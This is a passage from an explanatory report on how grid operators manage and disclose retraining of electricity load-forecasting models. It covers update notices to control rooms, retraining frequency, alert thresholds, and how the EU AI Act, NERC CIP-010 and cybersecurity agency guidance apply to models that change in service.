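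There is less evidence about grid staff. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, developed a way to measure experts' trust and workload when a machine-learning assistant helps them analyse possible equipment failures on a simulated grid. They illustrated it with one pilot participant. A grid operator could use a similar method in its training simulator, telling only some crews that the forecasting model has changed, then comparing how all the crews correct its forecasts during a simulated heatwave.

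NERC's white paper on AI in grid operations advises companies to teach operators that a self-updating system may be more or less reliable now than it was in the past. In a survey reported in the paper, 47% of respondents disagreed that they would know when such a system gives a bad answer. People who doubt that they can spot a bad answer have good reason to want notice of changes, though the survey measured confidence rather than skill and was not specifically about load forecasts.

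### Retraining less often

A grid operator can also give its staff fewer changes to cope with. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, a companion to the retail study described earlier, Zanotti (2025) tested how retraining affects the stability of forecasts. Forecasts are stable if successive forecasts for the same day differ little, and the main measure is the average percentage change from one to the next.

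The test added a mixed set of series from finance, industry and other fields to the retail data. Most models that learned from many series at once were about as stable or more stable when retrained less often. Their accuracy held up about as well as in the earlier study. For daily data, Zanotti recommends retraining about every 21 to 30 days.

Unlike shared models, models fitted to each series separately lost accuracy when they were retrained less often, though they became more stable. A grid operator with thousands of separate local models may therefore have to choose between stability and accuracy, while one with a single shared model may not. None of the test data came from a grid, and sales don't depend on the weather as load does.

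A load forecast should also change when the weather forecast changes, so stability alone is a poor target. Control-room operators need to know how much of a change in the load forecast comes from the model. Suppose that on Monday the forecast for Wednesday's peak in the invented region is 11,800 MW. On Tuesday the weather forecast is warmer, a new model enters service, and the load forecast rises to 12,050 MW. Engineers run the old model on Tuesday's weather forecast and get 11,900 MW, so the weather accounts for 100 MW of the increase and the new model for 150 MW.

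Without this breakdown, an operator might see a 250 MW rise, attribute it all to the heat and add the usual 150 MW. In a weighted blend such as PJM's, retraining one model would move the final forecast less, but the operator would find the cause even harder to identify.

### What a useful notice says

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) suggests that a notice should give the reason for the update in plain words and describe any changes in the system's performance, its outputs, and the conditions for which it is valid. The paper's example is software that helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After retraining, the software is slightly more accurate overall but recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients. The sample banner gives the date and the warning "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Doctors can open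 a short summary, and auditors get a full record.

Operators also need to know what to do with their existing corrections and how to return to the old model. A notice for the hot-evening example could contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | Day-ahead load model retrained on data up to 31 May; same inputs as before |
| Why | Forecasts for hot evenings were too low after households bought more air conditioners |
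| From when | Forecasts issued from 06:00 on 9 June |
| Where it is better | Working days above 90°F, 5 to 9 p.m.; forecasts are about 150 MW higher |
| Where it is worse or untested | Sunday mornings, average error up by 10 MW; no test on public holidays above 90°F |
| Existing corrections | Stop adding 150 MW for forecast bias on hot evenings; keep any addition made for spare capacity |
| How to return to the old model | The shift supervisor can restore it; the 150 MW correction then applies again |

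Operators may add 150 MW to a model's forecast for a hot evening because they know it runs too low, then stop when a new model fixes the error. If someone later restores the old model, the forecast will again be 150 MW too low, and nobody will be compensating for it. The system should therefore store each model together with the corrections that staff used with it.

The entry on where the model is worse will often be the hardest to write, because there are too few extreme days to test it properly. In that case, "untested" is more useful than an average error that comes mostly from mild days. The start time also needs care, because a forecast for Wednesday evening may come from the old model if issued in the morning and the new one if issued in the afternoon. Each forecast should therefore carry the version of the model that produced it. ERCOT already publishes which of its load models it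 was using at a given time, but without a version in the label, a retrained model under the same name could go unnoticed.

ERCOT's notice of July 2026 about its reserve shortfall is a real example of a grid operator explaining a model problem, but it came after the fact. A control room needs to hear about a change before the first forecast it affects. (Some laws also require companies to inform users, as the next section explains.)

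### The problem of too many notices

With 3,000 local models and monthly retraining, the invented region would produce an average of 100 notices a day. Operators would soon ignore them all, including the one that mattered. This is a strong objection to announcing every release, and Ferrario and Hatherley accept it. They propose a notice only when

Δ(*m*₀, *m*ᵢ) > *ε*,

where *m*₀ is a set of measurements of the system when it first entered service, *m*ᵢ is the same set after update *i*, Δ is a measure of the difference between them, and *ε* is a threshold that depends on the use.

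Removing a forecast's bias on a few hot evenings will hardly change its average error over the year. If the grid operator measures only that average, the control room will not be notified. It is better to measure how much the forecast changes under each of a fixed list of conditions and send a notice if any change exceeds the threshold.

In the earlier example of faulty meters, each monthly release lowered the forecast by about 8 MW, and the total reached 100 MW after a year. With a threshold of 50 MW, the number of notices also depends heavily on which of three possible baselines is used.

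| Each release compared with | Notices in the year |
|---|---|
| The previous release | 0 |
| The first model in service | 6 |
| The model in service at the last notice | 1 |

Comparing each release only with its predecessor misses the gradual decline. Comparing each release with the first model, as in the formula, reveals the decline in the seventh month but then produces a notice with every later release. Resetting the baseline after each notice avoids this repetition. Operators would then get a single notice that forecasts had fallen by 58 MW since the last notice, which might lead someone to check the meters.

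Changes above the threshold can differ in urgency. In the invented region, a change of 50 to 150 MW could appear in the shift handover notes. For a larger change near the peak, or any change that makes a standing correction wrong, an operator could have to confirm the notice before the control room uses the new model's forecasts. Other changes below 50 MW would go only into the engineers' log. For local models, the threshold should depend on the line's spare capacity, because 5 MW can matter on a line with a 100 MW limit.

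Confirmation also leaves a record of who knew about a change. In the stroke example, a doctor who is unaware of the update makes a harmful decision four days after it. The supplier can show that the software met its requirements and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Under the proposed rule, a supplier that decides an update is too small to announce has to record that decision and take responsibility for it.

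Graded notices are a sensible answer to the overload problem, but Ferrario and Hatherley did not test them on users, and an operator who clicks "confirm" may not have read the text. The screen where operators enter their adjustments is a better place for the most important information. When an operator adds 150 MW to the forecast on a hot evening, the software could show the current model's average error in similar conditions, how many evenings that average covers, and when the model last changed.

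Such a display would also help with models that adapt continuously, which have no release date to announce. In the earlier example, a Kalman filter corrected half of a 200 MW error in a week. An operator who added 200 MW at the start should add only about 100 MW a week later and almost nothing after two months. A daily figure for the model's remaining bias can show this decline, which a single notice can't.

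## Rules and guidance for models that change in service

Whether a company has to tell anyone that it has retrained a forecasting model depends on where it operates and what the forecast is for. The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that change after they enter service, but these rules may not cover grid forecasts and will not apply before December 2027. NERC's cybersecurity standards are mandatory in North America, but NERC wrote them for changes to computers and software, and it is unclear whether a change to a model's learned parameters counts. The most direct official advice on drift comes from cybersecurity agencies and is voluntary.

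### The EU AI Act and its new dates

Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including electricity supply.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists critical infrastructure among the systems with that date.

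A high-risk system already in service when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, equate such a change with a "substantial modification". Whether retraining counts as one could therefore decide whether an older forecasting model comes under the Act.

### Is a grid forecast a safety component?

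Article 3(14) of the 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55 is narrower, describing the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but "which are not necessary in order for the system to function". The recital's examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

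On the narrow reading, a regional load forecast is not a safety component, because the system needs it to function and it protects people only indirectly. A grid operator can't schedule power plants without some forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the reserve, the control-room operators and the protective equipment can still prevent harm.

The broad reading rests on the second half of the definition. A load forecast that is thousands of megawatts too low in severe cold can contribute to disconnections, and people can die without heating. On its page *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission justifies the category by the danger to life and the "appreciable disruptions" that a failure could cause, which fits a bad load forecast quite well. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to settle such questions, but they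 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The broad reading would cover too much, including weather forecasts and almost any other software whose errors could eventually lead to a blackout. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once, starting with its intended use as a safety component. The narrow reading is probably right for the main regional forecast.

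Congestion forecasts are harder to classify. Alliander uses them to keep cables and transformers from overloading, which is close to protecting their physical integrity, and a cable can carry power without a forecast. But the forecast only prompts a request to customers a day ahead, and other equipment protects the cables and transformers directly. The Act also classifies a system by its intended purpose, so it is harder to argue that a forecast has no safety function if its vendor advertises it as a way to prevent overloads.

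Article 6(3) also exempts a system on the Annex III list from being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task, and the provider documents that assessment. A forecast that a person reviews before acting might qualify, but one that automatically triggers curtailment would be much less likely to. The European Commission rejects all of these exemptions for fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres because the controls have a preventive role.

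### Changes planned before the first release

The provider of a high-risk forecasting system must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the EU AI Act's requirements, before the system enters service. For critical infrastructure, the provider does this without an outside inspector. Under Article 43(4), it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn in service, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

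In the invented region, such a description might specify monthly retraining on the past ten years of data with the same inputs, a maximum error at the evening peak, and a limit on how much the forecast may change at 100°F. The table applies the definition to four changes, assuming the load model is high-risk.

| Change | New assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining, with a result inside the planned limits | No |
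| Monthly retraining that makes peak forecasts much worse than planned | Probably, if the model no longer meets the accuracy requirement |
| A new input for data-centre capacity that the plan does not mention | Only if it affects compliance |
| Using a forecast assessed for planning to disconnect customers automatically | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

The second change should never enter service, and the provider would do better to withdraw it than to reassess it.

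A model with a Kalman filter clearly continues to learn. Scheduled retraining is less certain, but recital 128 describes continued learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, which seems to cover software that retrains and releases a model by itself. If an engineer starts each retraining by hand, the exemption may not apply. The provider can still argue that the change was planned, because planned changes also fall outside the general definition.

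The mention of performance is important because, if the plan described only the training method, all 12 retrainings in the earlier example would follow it, even though each added 15 MW to the error. A fixed limit on the error would stop the series, unlike a limit relative to the previous model.

A plan also has to allow for emergency changes. When France locked down in 2020, the most effective changes included a one-time jump in the Kalman filter's coefficients on a manually chosen date. A provider could describe this kind of change in advance, including who may make it and how to reverse it. Otherwise its staff might have to decide whether an emergency correction is a substantial modification while the forecast is off by 5%.

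### Who has to tell whom

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A grid operator that builds its own model and puts it into service is both provider and deployer. An operator that buys a model can become its provider under Article 25 if it makes a substantial modification, so retraining a vendor's model outside the vendor's plan carries some legal risk.

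Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that include the planned changes, the system's accuracy and any necessary maintenance. The deployer receives this information in advance, and it mostly describes what kind of change to expect. Article 13 does not require a notice to the control room for each release, so the provider and the deployer could both comply while an operator on shift still adds 150 MW to correct a bias that a recent release removed.

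Article 26 comes closer to the control room. The deployer has to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and a person who doesn't know which model is running can hardly oversee it well. The deployer also has to

- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system according to the instructions and report relevant information to the provider
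- suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

Suspending a load forecast is safe only if another forecast is ready. The logging period is short for seasonal models, because a company that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted the previous summer's logs by the time a July heatwave reveals a fault.

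The Act also covers feedback loops. Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The earlier example of the overloaded 100 MW line involves this kind of loop, and suitable measures would be a log of interventions and a corrected load series. Even if a company claimed that its model doesn't "continue to learn" because engineers retrain it by hand, it would still have responsibilities under Article 10, which separately requires providers to examine training data for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

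Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release. The Act doesn't name a measure for load forecasts, so a provider could try to satisfy this duty with a monthly average error, which would reveal little about peaks. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, Article 73 requires the provider to report the disruption no later than two days after becoming aware of it. That deadline would be hard to meet for silent degradation, since the provider first has to discover that the model was at fault.

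### NERC's configuration-change standard

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for the companies that run the North American transmission grid. CIP-010 governs changes to their more important computer systems. The version that took effect in October 2022 requires companies to record a baseline for each system, listing the operating system, commercial and open-source software with version numbers, custom software, open network ports and security patches.

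When a change departs from the baseline, the company must authorise and document it, check that it hasn't weakened certain cybersecurity controls, and update the baseline within 30 days. For the highest-impact systems, the company must also test the change before putting it into service, where technically feasible, and check for unrecorded changes at least every 35 days.

CIP-010 may not apply to a forecasting computer. NERC defines the main systems covered by these standards as those whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A forecast that sets power plant output every five minutes might meet that test. A day-ahead forecast probably wouldn't, because any harm would come hours later. But CIP-010 also covers other computers inside the same protected network, so it may still apply to a day-ahead model installed there.

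The standard doesn't mention learned parameters, so it is also unclear whether retraining changes the baseline. Retraining changes only a file of learned parameters and leaves the program the same. A company could treat that file as data, like the day's weather forecast, and record nothing. It could also treat the file as custom software, since the parameters determine the model's forecast as much as the code does.

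Under the data reading, upgrading OpenSTEF from version 3 to version 4 on a covered system needs authorisation because it changes a version number in the baseline, even if the forecasts stay nearly the same. Yet a retraining that makes the peak forecast 700 MW too low might need none. The software reading is unworkable for a Kalman filter, which changes its coefficients after every measurement, because nobody can authorise each change. For such a model, a company could sensibly record the updating program and its settings in the baseline and treat coefficient changes within fixed limits as normal operation, though an auditor might disagree.

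Even under the strictest reading, the required tests concern cybersecurity, so a model with very inaccurate peak forecasts would pass if its release left the access controls and other protections intact. The record of the change would still be useful because it shows when the model was released and who authorised it, which anyone investigating a bad forecast needs to know.

### NERC's advice on versions and data

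NERC's white paper on AI in grid operations recommends version control, change management and attention to data provenance. It also advises companies to train operators for self-updating systems. These recommendations are not enforceable, but they cover much of what CIP-010 leaves out.

Version control lets staff identify and restore every model that has been in service. For a forecasting model, each saved version has to include the settings, software libraries and training data as well as the parameters. Grid operators revise load records for months after they are first recorded, so rerunning the same training program on today's version of last year's data may produce a different model.

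Change management means someone reviews a change, records the reason for it and decides whether to release it. A company with thousands of local models can apply this to the retraining procedure rather than to each model. An engineer would approve the inputs, the release checks and the limits, and software would release any model that passes the checks and stays within the limits. This is close to the AI Act's idea of planned changes.

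Data provenance is the record of where data came from and how they have been changed. It is probably the most valuable of the three for retraining, because many of the faults described earlier can't be seen in the data alone. For example, a temperature series doesn't show that a technician corrected a 2-degree error in March, and a load series doesn't show which hours are measurements and which are estimates of what customers would have used without disconnections. If each reading comes with that information, engineers can correct or exclude the affected readings before training. Provenance can't help with a fault that nobody has found, such as a meter that reads slightly low.

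### The joint guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The lead authors were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). The advice is voluntary. It mainly covers machine learning and large language models, but companies may also apply it to traditional statistical models.

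The agencies list model drift among the main risks. They attribute it to new data that the original training data don't represent, and add that changes to the physical process can also affect a model's performance. The first is roughly input shift and the second concept drift. They also warn that false alarms distract operators, and advise companies to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

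Several of their recommendations apply directly to a forecast that retrains itself:

- Keep an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them.
- Log inputs, outputs and timestamps, and record the AI system under its own identity.
- Define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a backup.
- Set safe operating bounds that can reveal drift or harmful changes to a model.
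- Set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system when performance or safety falls too low.

The inventory would show, for example, that a reserve calculation depends on the load forecast, so a new load model may also require a new reserve estimate. Operating bounds are good at catching large errors. In the invented region, a bound could reject a forecast of zero or 40,000 MW, but not one 100 MW too low.

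A badly chosen threshold for returning to a non-AI system can make forecasts worse. Suppose last week's load, the simplest fallback, has a mean absolute error of 500 MW, and the software switches to it whenever the main model's daily error exceeds 300 MW. After a day with an error of 350 MW, the switch would probably make the next forecast less accurate. A better rule is to switch only when the fallback has recently been more accurate or the main model can't run. This requires scoring the fallback every day, and the rule can still fail on the first day of a heatwave.

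The agencies also tell companies to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data" (operational technology data), which they expect to improve precision and reduce false positives and negatives. This advice is hard to reconcile with keeping a known good state, because a continuously changing model soon differs from the version that staff judged good. New data can also contain the faults that operating bounds are supposed to catch. If software recalculates the bounds from the same data, a slow meter fault will shift the model and the bounds together, and no alarm will go off.

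Companies can reasonably follow both pieces of advice. The same passage first recommends validating models in simulated environments before deployment, so "continuously" need not mean that every update goes straight into service. Software can retrain a candidate every day while the approved model stays in place. Engineers can keep that model, its bounds and a fixed set of stress periods as the reference, and replace them only after a separate decision. If a model adapts in service, they can run a frozen copy alongside it and investigate when the two forecasts differ too much.

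This arrangement is somewhat slower, and a frozen model can be dangerous after a real change such as the French lockdown. The agencies don't say how a company should choose between a known good model that has become outdated and a newer one that nobody has fully tested. They do recommend involving people in critical decisions, which would at least leave this choice to a person.

### What utilities can show in practice

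*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) assesses uses of AI in electricity transmission and distribution (T&D) by the harm a failure could do. High-consequence actions, such as automatically disconnecting lines, may need a fallback and a manual mode, while customer energy reports can tolerate more automation. A forecast failure could do little or great harm depending on which decisions use the forecast, which supports treating the main regional model more strictly than a substation model.

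Stewart and colleagues find no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector and expect standards to develop more slowly than AI use. They add that voluntary advice can be hard for smaller utilities to follow, because they tend to buy AI tools and often lack the bargaining power to make vendors change them. Under the joint guidance, companies should negotiate contracts that disclose AI features and let the operator disable them, but a small cooperative may have to accept the vendor's retraining schedule.

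On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of all their AI uses within 60 days, along with their policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those procedures with accepted frameworks for AI governance. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

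The order defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That clearly includes a learned load forecast, and the commission cites predictions of electricity use as an existing application. The commission's concerns include configuration errors and "functional brittleness". The order opened an inquiry and did not find any utility's model unsafe, though Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. It applies to utilities, so it probably doesn't cover New York's transmission grid operator, which answers mainly to federal regulators.

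A twice-yearly inventory would show which companies forecast with machine learning, but a model retrained every month would change about six times between reports. The inventory would therefore reveal little about retraining unless the commission also asked for release dates, rejected candidate models and forecast errors at peak demand.

Records may also be a problem. In October 2026, one expert told Utility Dive that few utilities would be able to trace afterwards which inputs an AI system had used, what it had done with them and why (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). This is one person's judgement about AI in general, and some load forecasts, including ERCOT's, are better documented than that.

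To find out why a forecast for 6 p.m. on a day last July was too low, an investigator would need the weather forecast the model used, the exact model version, its training data and any manual changes control-room operators made. If the company stored only the final forecast and the measured load, the investigator could calculate the error but not tell whether the weather forecast, the retraining or a person had caused it.
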